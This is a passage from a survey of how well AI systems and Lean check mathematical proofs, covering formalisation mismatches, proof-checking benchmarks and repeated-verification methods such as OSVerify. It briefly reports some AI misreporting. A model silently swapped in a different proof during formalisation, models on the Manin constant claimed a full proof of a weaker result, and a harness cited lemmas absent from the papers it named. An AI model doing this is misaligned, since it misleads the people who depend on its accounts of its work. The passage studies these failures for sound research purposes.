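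The audit also includes a mistaken objection. A reviewer of another chapter reported that a condition was reversed, but the software used to extract the text had dropped a bar over a symbol, turning the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was correct for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after looking at the original.

### Written proofs that differ from the formal ones

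Even when the formal statement is perfect, the written proof remains unchecked. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x ≥ −1. Their deliberately faulty proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra to turn the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Naik and colleagues saw language models make the same kind of silent repair when acting as checkers, but here the repaired proof also comes with a certificate.

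In the usual procedure, a model revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and nothing checks whether the code still follows the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different one, so the procedure gives it an incentive to depart from what was written.

A famous result had a similar but less dramatic mismatch between its paper and its Lean code. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared two estimates in the paper with the closest theorems in the Lean code. In the first, the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using a source function's derivatives up to order m + 4, while the Lean version needs derivatives up to order m + 5. The second estimate, about pressure, has a different bound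 and a different argument in Lean.

Neither mismatch undermines the main theorem, because the completed Lean proof does not use the paper's stronger estimates. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The mismatches matter to someone who wants to reuse the lemmas, since a mathematician who cites the paper's estimate with m + 4 derivatives relies on a written argument that Lean has not checked.

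Published papers may also claim more than the formal proof covers. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six OpenAI papers from December about "exotic" four-dimensional spheres, which have the topology of an ordinary sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many, which that proof does not cover.

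Authors can list the differences between a paper's statements and their formal versions. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) includes a table matching its formalised statements with the Lean theorems that prove them. It notes, for example, that one formal condition requires graphs of degree at least 7 where the paper requires 5, which is harmless because every random graph in the paper has a larger degree. It also identifies a lemma left unformalised because the Lean proof takes another route.

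Finding mismatches may be getting easier too. When Bastounis and colleagues pointed GPT-6 Astra Ultra to the relevant passage, it described each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches in about three minutes. They still had to confirm its answers by hand, a process they call delicate and very time-consuming.

A computer can check a proof of a statement before mathematicians understand the original proof. Quanta Magazine reports that Levent Alpöge found an object that, according to an influential 1996 paper, could not exist. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI proved a version of the statement in Lean. Mohammed Abouzaid told the magazine that the Lean proof was making mathematicians confident in the statement, but that work on understanding Alpöge's proof and its connection to the formal one had "just begun".

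### The cost of formalising research

For a long time, the main objection to proof assistants was the labour they required. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, says that writing formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. Research takes even more labour, because a new theorem may depend on decades of earlier work that no library of formal proofs contains. Critics could reasonably say that formal checking was most practical for the proofs that least needed it.

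Results from 2026 answer much of this objection. In August, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Claude had to formalise large areas of algebra and analysis, and Anthropic reports that the work took 11 days and was largely autonomous. Buzzard, who has led a human project to formalise the theorem, confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. New results now also often come with formal proofs. OpenAI released Lean code with the Navier–Stokes paper, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the problem with Alpöge, also reported Lean-verified proofs.

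Formal proofs are still far from universal. By Leech and colleagues' count, most of the results in OpenAI's October release lacked complete Lean certificates. The code can also be hard to reuse. According to Anthropic's technical report on the Fermat proof, the proof has about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems, and is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept.

The kernel has checked all those lines, so to trust the theorem a person needs to read only the final statement and every definition it uses. For Fermat's Last Theorem, those definitions cover little more than whole numbers and powers. For Connes's conjecture, they include von Neumann algebras and property (T), so only a specialist who can also read Lean can confirm the statement.

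## Which classes of error get past the best checkers

The evidence is mixed on which errors are hardest to catch. In the audit by Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, all eight research-level proofs depended on a hidden premise, and on PRMBench the models did worst on missing prerequisites, which suggests that hidden premises are the hardest. But when Kong and colleagues examined the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 had accepted, most of the flaws were in the reasoning and only one was in an assumption. Much of this disagreement comes from how the researchers count and label errors.

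### AdvancedMathBench

AdvancedMathBench, which Kong and colleagues described in July 2026, has two parts. One tests how well models write proofs. It has 245 problems, 200 from undergraduate courses and textbooks and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. The other tests how well models check proofs, and consists of 888 model-written proofs with the expert labels described earlier, which separate fatal errors from recoverable ones. (An earlier abstract by Kong and colleagues gives 296 problems and higher scores for GPT-5.5, so figures quoted elsewhere may differ.)

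Kong and colleagues selected the 888 proofs by having a smaller open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, check each candidate proof several times. They kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied and dropped those that were trivial for it to judge. This makes the test harder, but it also changes the mix of errors. Few examples will remain of any class of error that Intern catches every time. Errors that it misses every time could also drop out, because its verdicts on those proofs would not vary either.

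### What GPT-5.5 gets wrong and what it misses

At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 proved 64.5% of the undergraduate problems and 48.9% of the harder ones, which leaves 94 failures. Errors of strategy account for 43.6% of them, errors of reasoning for 27.7% and errors of assumption for 12.8%. Only one (1.1%) was a computational error. Kong and colleagues judged these proofs with an automatic verifier they had trained on expert labels. The verifier rejected about one in five sound proofs in a separate set, so some of the 94 may be sound.

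GPT-5.5 accepted 112 flawed proofs as a checker. The error was in the reasoning in 66.1% of them, in the structure in 22.3%, and in the assumptions in 0.9%. The table gives the number of proofs for each type of error, with Intern for comparison.

| Type of error | GPT-5.5's own failures | Flawed proofs GPT-5.5 accepted | Flawed proofs Intern accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical leap | 13 | 51 | 100 |
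| Computational error | 1 | 15 | 32 |
| Incomplete argument | 1 | 14 | 45 |
| Misread problem | 14 | 11 | 33 |
| Wrong reference to an earlier step | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| False mathematical claim | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Circular reasoning | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Misapplied theorem | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unjustified assumption | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Trying to prove the opposite | 27 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 13 | 1 | 1 |

GPT-5.5 made one computational error in its own failed proofs but missed 15 in proofs it checked. Kong and colleagues conclude from contrasts like this that a model that can avoid an error can't necessarily spot it in someone else's work. But the proofs GPT-5.5 checked came from a range of models, and weaker models make more of these mistakes. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that arithmetic and algebra errors make up 23.2% of reasoning errors and that models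 with tens of billions of parameters can still struggle with individual calculations. Redoing the calculations with software should catch at least some of the 15 errors GPT-5.5 missed.

Some of the 112 missed errors matter less than others. Kong and colleagues define a wrong reference to an earlier step as one attached to an otherwise correct statement, so at least some of the 11 proofs where this error was missed probably needed only a small correction. The experts could also mark a small omitted justification as a recoverable error, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 51 missed leaps were of this kind.

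GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 sound proofs. In 94 of these cases it was too strict, for example because it treated a conventional omission as a serious gap. Some of the many leaps it missed may therefore be gaps that it noticed but accepted, because its standard for what a proof can leave out differs from that of experts.

### Shares of misses and miss rates

A class can account for most of the missed errors simply because it is common. Suppose a collection has 80 reasoning errors and 20 hidden premises, and a checker performs as follows.

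| Class | Errors in the collection | Missed | Share of all misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning errors | 80 | 40 | 71% | 50% |
| Hidden premises | 20 | 16 | 29% | 80% |

Reasoning errors make up 71% of the misses (40 out of 56), but a hidden premise is much more likely to get past the checker. Each class's share of the misses is useful for knowing which errors remain among accepted proofs. Finding the class that is hardest to catch requires the miss rate, which is the number of misses in a class divided by the total number of errors in that class.

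Kong and colleagues report only the shares. Their expert labels don't give the totals directly, because the annotation form has fields for each error's location and severity and for a comment, but not for its type. To get the totals, someone would have to classify the comments on all the flawed proofs, including those that GPT-5.5 correctly rejected.

Because both checkers read the same 888 proofs, comparing them gives upper limits on the share of errors GPT-5.5 missed. Intern accepted 100 proofs with a logical leap, so the collection contains at least 100. GPT-5.5 accepted 51, so it missed at most 51% of them. The same calculation gives limits of 47% for computational errors and 42% for structural errors. For the two types of assumption error together, GPT-5.5 missed one out of at least five, or at most 20%. These limits assume that Kong and colleagues classified each error the same way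 for both checkers.

So GPT-5.5 missed at most half of the assumption errors in this collection. This is weak evidence that they are not the hardest class to catch. If the collection has only five of them, one miss is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 66% at the 95% confidence level. The 51% figure for logical leaps is also only an upper limit, and their actual miss rate could be far lower.

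### Are logical leaps and hidden premises the same flaw?

Kong and colleagues use "unjustified assumption" for a condition that a proof's author adds to the problem, usually to make the proof easier. In their example, a proof assumes that a space is finite-dimensional although the problem doesn't say so. A logical leap is a nontrivial intermediate conclusion without an adequate proof. In their example, a proof asserts without argument that a certain space splits into simpler pieces. Both errors are hidden premises under the definition used in the earlier sections.

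Most of the eight proofs in the premise audit would not count as "unjustified assumption" errors in Kong and colleagues' scheme, because none clearly adds a convenient condition to the problem. Three misapply theorems, which is a separate error type in that scheme. The proof that gets its conclusion from a "standard argument" would be a logical leap. The false claim that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the free-field measure could count as either a logical leap or a false mathematical claim.

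Assumption errors make up 0.9% of GPT-5.5's misses if none of the missed leaps counts as a hidden premise, and 46% (52 out of 112) if all of them do. That range is wide enough that the audit and AdvancedMathBench don't contradict each other. The audit also didn't test whether a strong checker would accept its eight proofs.

A more useful distinction may be whether the author states the unsupported claim or leaves something out.

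### Tests with planted errors

Planting errors supplies the missing totals, because the experimenter knows how many there are. Madiraju (2026) did this with 150 school arithmetic problems in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*. Each judge had to decide whether the answer followed from an intact solution, a version with a required step deleted, and a version with a plausible but invented fact added. The table shows how often each judge rejected the solution.

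| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

A deleted step resembles a logical leap, and an invented fact resembles a hidden premise, except that it is stated openly. Only the largest judge treated them differently, catching invented facts about six times as often as deleted steps. Madiraju had predicted the opposite. The results from the three smaller judges are less informative because those judges accepted most solutions of every kind, and Qwen2.5-3B accepted almost all of them.

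The experiment used small models and easy problems, and a judge can often infer a deleted step from the rest of the solution. Accepting such a solution is defensible, since the question was only whether the answer followed. So the experiment shows that these judges are insensitive to omissions, which is a weaker finding than showing that they accept invalid arguments.

Madiraju's main experiment suggests that a hidden premise can escape notice partly because the proof depends on it. Models answered questions that included a claim with no support in the original problem. When the question said that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for a total in dollars, one model replied that the problem gave no financial information. When the question said instead that Jones sold each item for $3, the same model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42. Across four models, making the unsupported claim usable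 lowered the rate of objections by 8 to 30 percentage points. A hidden premise in a proof is always usable in this sense, because the proof needs it to reach its conclusion. But these models were answering questions rather than checking proofs, and nobody had told them to reject claims that came with the question.

Checkers can also miss small numerical errors. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) took 720 correct solutions to problems with final answers and damaged each one in four ways. One change slightly altered a number in the middle of the reasoning, for example by one, and left the final answer unchanged. The table shows how often three judges accepted the solutions before and after that change.

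| Judge | Original solution | One number changed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 90% | 92% |

Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning but keeping the correct answer also made little difference. When Taşaltı and colleagues changed only the final answer, the two larger judges rejected far more solutions. They rejected fewer when the wrong number also replaced the right one throughout the reasoning. Their verdicts seem to depend mainly on whether the reasoning and the answer agree.

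The 98% miss rate for arithmetic slips may not carry over to finished proofs. The solutions were long records of a model's thinking, and changing one number didn't alter the lines after it, so the slip was more like a misprint than a mistake that spreads. A proof of a given statement also has no separate answer for the judge to compare with the reasoning. Still, the result is a good reason to check arithmetic with a program, even when a strong model is reading the proof.

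GPT-5.5 shows a related weakness with unfinished work. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compares its grades with those of a strict automatic grader and identifies ten cases where GPT-5.5 was wrong to accept a response. Eight of the ten responses stopped in the middle of the reasoning without giving a final answer, and GPT-5.5 credited the reasoning anyway. (It saw only the last 12,000 characters of each response, but that includes the place where the answer should have been.)

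### Newer checkers on proofs labelled by Lean

In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and three recent Claude models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) in *LeanPRM*. For the test, a Claude model wrote proofs in which every sentence had a matching line of Lean. It wrote each proof in one attempt, without seeing Lean's response. If a line failed, a second model decided whether the mathematics was wrong or only the code. If the mathematics was wrong, they marked that step and every later one incorrect.

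The test has 100 correct and 100 incorrect proofs, and a model succeeds on a proof only if it labels every step correctly. Success rates ranged from 71.7% for Sonnet 5 to 80.3% for Opus 5. All four models failed on the same 26 proofs. If their failures were independent, one would expect fewer than one such proof, so either the models share weaknesses or some of the test's own labels are wrong.

At least some of the labels look wrong. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Opus 5 review 30 steps labelled "unjustified assumption" without showing it the labels, and it rated 13 of the steps as sound.

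One of the 26 proofs concerns a set of 1,985 different whole numbers with no prime factor above 23. The goal is to show that four of them multiply to a fourth power. Each number is assigned a pattern based on which of the nine possible primes divide it an odd number of times, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. Two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a square, so Step 5 sets aside matching pairs until at most 512 numbers remain.

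The argument in step 5, as written in prose, is sound, although it is labeled an unjustified assumption. The gap is in step 6, which counts the square roots of the products as if every pair had a different one. The pairs 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 both give 16, so they share the root 4. The gap is easy to repair, because the four numbers in two such pairs multiply to a fourth power, here 4⁴. Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 accepted every step. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6, which is probably where the proof first goes wrong, but their answers are scored as wrong.

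Another of the 26 is a clearer miss. The proof is supposed to give two numbers at which a sum of quadratic functions is zero. It stops at step 19, after introducing a symbol for the sum of some coefficients, without giving either number. All four models accepted every step. No step is false, so a checker can notice the problem only by comparing the end of the proof with the claim.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues don't report the checkers' accuracy by class of error. They use "unjustified assumption" for any claim that the earlier steps don't support, which is closer to what Kong and colleagues call a logical leap, so the two sets of labels can't be compared directly. Their test doesn't measure how well these models catch misapplied theorems. They removed proofs whose first error was labelled a misapplied theorem, because 26 of the 30 such steps that Opus 5 reviewed turned out to be sound.

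### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted don't include the ones it rejected for a bad reason. To measure this failure, Kong and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b compare each checker's objections with the experts' comments. An objection matches only if it identifies the same step and gives essentially the same reason. A checker gets full credit for finding all the relevant errors, 0.75 for a basic match, 0.5 for a poor one, and nothing for the wrong verdict.

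The overall score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the scores on sound and flawed proofs. Taking the reasons into account lowered this score by 9.0 points on average. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 65.1, and no model scored above 55.8 on the flawed proofs.

The drop of 9.0 points probably understates the problem, because a checker gets half credit for rejecting a flawed proof even if it misses the fatal error. A checker that rejected every flawed proof but always missed the fatal error could still score 50 on them. An author who relied on its objections would repair the wrong steps and leave the fatal error in place.

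Rewarding a verifier for good reasons during training seems to help it catch flawed proofs. Kong and colleagues trained one version of their verifier on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons. On 94 proofs kept out of training, the version trained on both rejected 72.1% of the flawed ones, compared with 67.3% for the other version, even when the researchers scored only the verdicts.

### Proving skill and checking skill

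Kong and colleagues tested whether the best provers are also the best checkers, using 31 qualifying-exam problems that appear in both parts of AdvancedMathBench. The checking task used 91 proofs. The table shows some of the 11 models. The scores on flawed proofs take into account the reasons a model gives.

| Model | Score for writing proofs | Sound proofs accepted | Score on flawed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
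| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 62.1 | 53.3 | 63.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8 | 96.5 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 68.5 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 99.5 | 41.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7 | 95.9 | 32.5 |

Better provers tended to be better at rejecting flawed proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.784 (1 means two rankings agree exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated). But proving skill correlated only weakly with the overall checking score (0.214), because strong provers also tended to reject more sound proofs. The correlation between proving skill and the share of sound proofs accepted was −0.492. GLM-5.2 had the best overall checking score of the 11 models, although it ranked seventh as a prover.

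The correlation of 0.784 is uncertain because it comes from only 11 models, two of which are the same model at different settings. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.95. The correlation falls to about 0.6 without the two weakest provers, Intern and gpt-oss-120b, which also had the lowest scores on flawed proofs.

Strictness could explain part of what remains. A model that objects to more proofs, sound or flawed, will reject more flawed ones even if it understands them no better. GPT-5.5 accepted barely half of the sound proofs. But strictness alone wouldn't help a model identify which step is wrong and why, so the correlation probably reflects some skill too.

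*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) supports a link between being able to solve a problem and being able to check a solution to it, though on a different task. Its judges look for solutions that reach the right answer by a shortcut, such as finding a root by repeatedly halving an interval when the problem was meant to test analysis. They tend to miss shortcuts on problems they could not solve themselves. If the same is true of proofs, a checker will miss more errors on open research problems than on exam questions, whatever the class of error.

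## Whether repeated checks find what one check misses

A language model's verdict on a proof can change from one run to the next, so a second check may catch an error that the first missed. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method based on this variation. The model checks a proof several times, and the proof passes only if every check accepts it.

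### The arithmetic of pessimistic verification

Suppose a single check misses an error with probability m and rejects a sound proof with probability f. If n checks are independent, they all miss the error with probability mⁿ, and at least one rejects a sound proof with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The table uses m = 40% and f = 5%.

| Number of checks | All miss the error | At least one rejects a sound proof |
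|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 16% | 10% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 19% |
| 8 | 0.07% | 34% |

If 90 of 100 proofs are flawed, one check accepts about 36 of the flawed proofs and 9 or 10 of the sound ones, so nearly four in five accepted proofs are flawed. Requiring proofs to pass eight independent checks would eliminate almost all the flawed ones and leave six or seven sound ones. A reader could then trust nearly every accepted proof, but the checks would also reject about three sound ones.

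Majority voting doesn't have this effect. Suppose a single check catches a certain error only 40% of the time. A majority vote of nine such checks misses it 73% of the time. The pessimistic rule misses it only when all nine checks do, which happens 1% of the time. In early tests on olympiad proofs, Huang and colleagues found that majority voting hardly changed a model's performance, while the pessimistic rule kept improving it as they added checks.

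### Shared blind spots

These calculations assume that the checks are independent, but repeated checks by one model are not, because every run relies on the same training. If the model has learned a theorem without one of its conditions, every run is likely to accept a proof that ignores the condition.

Suppose the model always misses 30% of errors and misses each of the others one time in seven. A single check misses 40% of errors overall. Eight checks catch almost all of the second group but none of the first, so they miss 30%, about 450 times as many as the table predicts. In general, if q is the chance of missing a particular error, the share that n checks miss is the average of qⁿ over all errors. This share is never less than the nth power of the average q, and the two are equal only if every error is equally hard to catch.

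Tests with many repeated checks suggest that blind spots like these are common. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, gpt-oss-120b judged each solution up to 64 times, with a cutoff on the number of objections that kept false alarms below 5%. It rejected 41.4% of flawed Putnam competition solutions with 16 checks and 39.7% with 64. On First Proof problems, it rejected 35.6% of flawed solutions with either number of checks. Different models can also share blind spots. In the test with Lean labels, four recent models all failed on the same 26 proofs.

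Repeated checks can also keep flagging the same correct proof. The same paper used 100 correct Putnam solutions to choose a cutoff, and that cutoff implies that all 16 checks flagged at least two of them. If the checks were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, this would essentially never happen.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested weaker checkers in 2025 on finding errors in scientific papers. Across eight runs, the models rarely found the same errors again, so more runs would have found more errors. But the best model, o3, found only 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its objections were right, so a reader would have had to sort through many false alarms.

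### Results of pessimistic verification

Huang and colleagues tried three versions of the method. The simple version repeats the same check of the whole proof. The vertical version splits the proof into short chunks and has the model focus on one chunk at a time. The progressive version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, for at most seven checks in three rounds, and stops as soon as it finds an error.

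The progressive version did best for the computation it used. On 1,000 expert-graded solutions to olympiad problems, it raised the share of flawed solutions that GPT-5 mini rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of sound solutions the model accepted from 92% to 85%.

Repeated checking helps, but far less than it would if the checks were independent. An error usually lies in one half and one quarter of the proof, so up to three of the seven checks cover it closely. Three independent checks that each miss 34% of errors would together miss about 4%, but the method missed 18%. The comparison is rough because checking a quarter of a proof may work better or worse than checking the whole, and the method splits short proofs less finely.

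Huang and colleagues examined cases where the method had rejected a proof that the human graders had passed. They sorted the objections by hand and found that some of the apparent false alarms were real errors.

| Checker | Serious error or gap | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

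For the three stronger models, 27 of the 50 rejections pointed to a serious flaw that the graders had missed. The weakest model's objections were nearly all unfounded, so repeating its checks mostly adds more false objections. The people who sorted the objections had also designed the method, which may have biased them in its favor.

Mislabelled proofs can't explain all the false alarms, though. *One-Sided Verification* also tested the pessimistic rule with 16 checks on 50 official Putnam solutions, which are very unlikely to be wrong. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini rejected more than 10% of them.

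Huang and colleagues also used the method to help Gemini 3 Pro revise its own proofs. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini scored 13 points out of 42 without checks, 17 with twelve simple checks per round and 22 with progressive checks. The progressive run used about eight times as many tokens as the run without checks. On one problem the score fell from 6 to 4. Gemini made only one attempt per problem, so the five-point difference between the two kinds of checking could be luck.

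### Checking the objections

OSVerify, the method in *One-Sided Verification*, uses most of its repeated checks to test possible errors it has already listed. A proposer reads the whole solution, then its halves and quarters, and lists the possible errors. A validator is given the problem, the full solution and one possible error, which it classifies as not real, minor or substantial. The validator runs 16 times on each possible error, and OSVerify rejects the solution if enough of those runs classify the same error as substantial.

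Judging one specific objection is easier than judging a whole proof, just as confirming a suspected misprint is easier than finding one. The table shows the percentage of flawed solutions that each method rejected with gpt-oss-120b while rejecting at most 5% of the sound ones.

| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if any of 16 checks objects | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
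| Reject if enough of 16 checks object | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

The zeros mean the pessimistic rule raised too many false alarms to meet the limit. OSVerify's advantage doesn't come only from more computing. With about 128,000 tokens per solution on the Putnam problems, it rejected 86.2% of the flawed solutions, while ordinary voting rejected 41.4%.

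The Putnam figures may overstate how well the trained validator works. All the sound Putnam solutions are official ones and all the flawed ones came from models, so a checker could do well partly by recognising the style. The First Proof collection mixes human and AI solutions, but it has only 35 sound ones, so a 5% limit on false alarms allows only one. The cutoffs in the table also come from the solutions used to test the methods. With a cutoff chosen on other Putnam solutions, OSVerify still rejected 45 of 58 flawed solutions and only 2 of 50 sound ones.

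### Research papers that had passed other checks

Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes how OSVerify performed on new research. Liu helped develop OSVerify, so these are its developers' own cases. They don't include a count of false alarms.

OSVerify examined eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems, including the Kakeya problem in four dimensions and Erdős's unit-distance problem, and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed. The main conclusions of all eleven papers survived, so the mistakes were recoverable in the sense used here. Liu leaves the details to the project's website and doesn't sort the mistakes by type, so the cases provide evidence of how often errors get through but little evidence of which types do.

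The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew from its October release had a sign error, according to Liu. This arithmetic slip was serious enough to invalidate all three. It may never have been subject to a careful check, since about half of the manuscripts in that release were unverified.

The best-documented case is a proof about the Manin constant. An elliptic curve is a smooth curve with a cubic equation, such as y² = x³ − x. If the equation's coefficients are rational, a modular curve maps onto the elliptic curve, and the Manin constant compares standard ways of measuring on the two curves. Yuri Manin conjectured that the constant is always 1 or −1 for one particular curve in each family of related elliptic curves. Chi, Liu and Nie proved this with heavy use of AI in *On the Manin Constant* (2026).

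In their first attempt, in early October, the models changed the problem. They claimed to have proved the conjecture, but the three mathematicians found that the models had proved only that the constant divides the degree of the map. The models reached the full result after many more prompts.

Chi then ran twelve independent checks of a later draft with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and none reported a mistake. Liu found one by running OSVerify with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra. The draft claimed that a certain power series, L_E, has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve E over the p-adic numbers (which include the rational numbers and many others). If L_E is the curve's formal logarithm, as the notation suggests, its coefficients come from those of the curve, which need not be rational. The claim would then be true for curves with rational coefficients but false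 in general.

This error comes closest to an explicit hidden premise, a claim stated as fact but true only in a less general form. It affected three places in the draft, and OSVerify suggested a repair for each. A further run with GPT-6 Astra found nothing else.

If the twelve checks had been independent and each had a 40% chance of missing the mistake, all twelve would have missed it about once in 60,000 tries. It is much more likely that both models had trouble with this particular error. At the 95% confidence level, twelve misses out of twelve imply that a single check misses this error at least 78% of the time. But this case is known because all twelve checks failed, so it can't be used to estimate how often repeated checks all miss an error.

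In a third case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof that two ways of constructing a basis in representation theory give the same result, and Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. Liu doesn't say what either error was.

In all these cases, a different way of checking found errors that repeating the same check had missed. In earlier results, twelve different prompts also did better than one prompt run twelve times. Repetition alone can help a little, but even Pseudo-Formalization still missed many known errors in published papers after eight runs.

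### First Proof's referees

First Proof's second round, in June 2026, compared systems that check their own work with one that simply answered the question. Abouzaid and colleagues recruited 30 referees, three for each of the ten problems, who did most of the grading at a two-day meeting at Harvard. The referees knew each system only by an animal name. They could ask one another to explain a piece of mathematics but had to reach their own verdicts.

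The four systems produced 39 solutions. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution passed, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. For two more, the best solution needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the tenth, Larry Guth's problem in metric geometry.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 to run on the whole set. Two harnesses that relied mainly on the same model cost far more, with ProofCouncil at $3,186 and one from UCLA at $4,799. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that a harness can improve on its base model, but at a substantial cost.

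Problem 3 illustrates how uncertain that improvement is. It concerns coins that each land heads with probability p and have weights that add up to 1. The question is for which p the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. Running ProofCouncil on it cost $712, and its partial answer passed with minor revisions. Running UCLA's harness cost $637, and all three referees recommended rejecting its answer. ChatGPT's answer cost $16 and was also rejected.

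The UCLA solution depended on a lemma that the referees disproved with a counterexample. The harness presented this lemma and another as consequences of published work, but neither seems to appear in the cited papers. These are fabricated citations by the definitions used here, and the harness did not catch them even though it was supposed to check its citations.

The referees also reported other kinds of error. On Problem 1, Momus tried to prove the opposite of the correct answer. Its solution to Problem 2, about a variant of the paper Möbius band, was circular because it relied on a theorem by Richard Schwartz that was essentially the statement to be proved. The theorem also didn't apply, because it covers maps that preserve distances and the maps in the problem stretch and shrink them. Momus did present this solution as only partial.

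The referees flagged a wrong or unsupported citation in at least 12 of the 39 solutions, and many others left out work they should have credited. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting Schwartz's earlier proof, and two of those solutions didn't cite it. *From Solvers to Research* notes that First Proof assesses correctness and attribution separately, so a missing credit didn't make a proof fail.

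By the third round, in October, the best system solved nine of the ten problems. Better provers make fewer errors, but these scores don't show whether the remaining errors have become harder to catch.

### Errors that human experts miss

OSVerify rechecked Hard2Verify and found flaws in five of the 42 solutions (12%) that Hard2Verify's expert annotators had passed. Another expert confirmed each correction.

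The five errors were not especially subtle. One solution was circular because it justified a claim about an event by saying that the event was equivalent to itself. Another cited a nonexistent theorem to get a probability of 1/2, when the correct value is about 1/3. A third treated an upper bound as an exact value, and a fourth left out half of the proof, which takes a full page in the official solution.

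The remaining solution was about a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. It wrongly claimed that every cut must then run all the way across, and the rest of the solution depended on this claim. If you cut a square in half horizontally and then cut only the bottom half vertically, the vertical cut stops at the horizontal one, at a point that is a corner of the two lower pieces but not of the upper one.

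OSVerify also found mistakes in work published by top mathematics journals, whose authors then revised the papers. These examples show that human review misses some errors, but not how often, because nobody counted the errors the same referees caught.

Measuring how often a model's objections are right also required experts. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proofs of each of the 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. An AI judge marked 29 of the 1,395 proofs as wrong, and two human experts agreed with it on 26 of them, or 90% (95% confidence interval about 73% to 98%). The experts read every proof the judge had marked as wrong but only a sample of the rest, so the study measures the judge's precision much better than its recall.

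That precision is far better than o3's 6.1% in 2025, but the tasks are very different. Euclid's propositions are short and famous, and each proof could use only a fixed list of earlier results. A checker of a research paper has to judge many more steps and has no such list.

The same experiment shows that errors in writing proofs aren't independent either. Opus failed on 9, 7 and 10 propositions in its three runs. If the failures were independent, the expected number of propositions failing in two runs would be about 0.5, but four did. None failed in all three, so writing the proof again usually fixed the error.

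### Are model-written proofs harder to check?

Many mathematicians find AI proofs hard to follow. *AI has its own style* collects some of their complaints, including that the proofs dwell on trivial details and are "not written for humans". Liu, who helped develop the research agent Danus, says its papers are hard to read quickly because they compress steps and use unusual notation.

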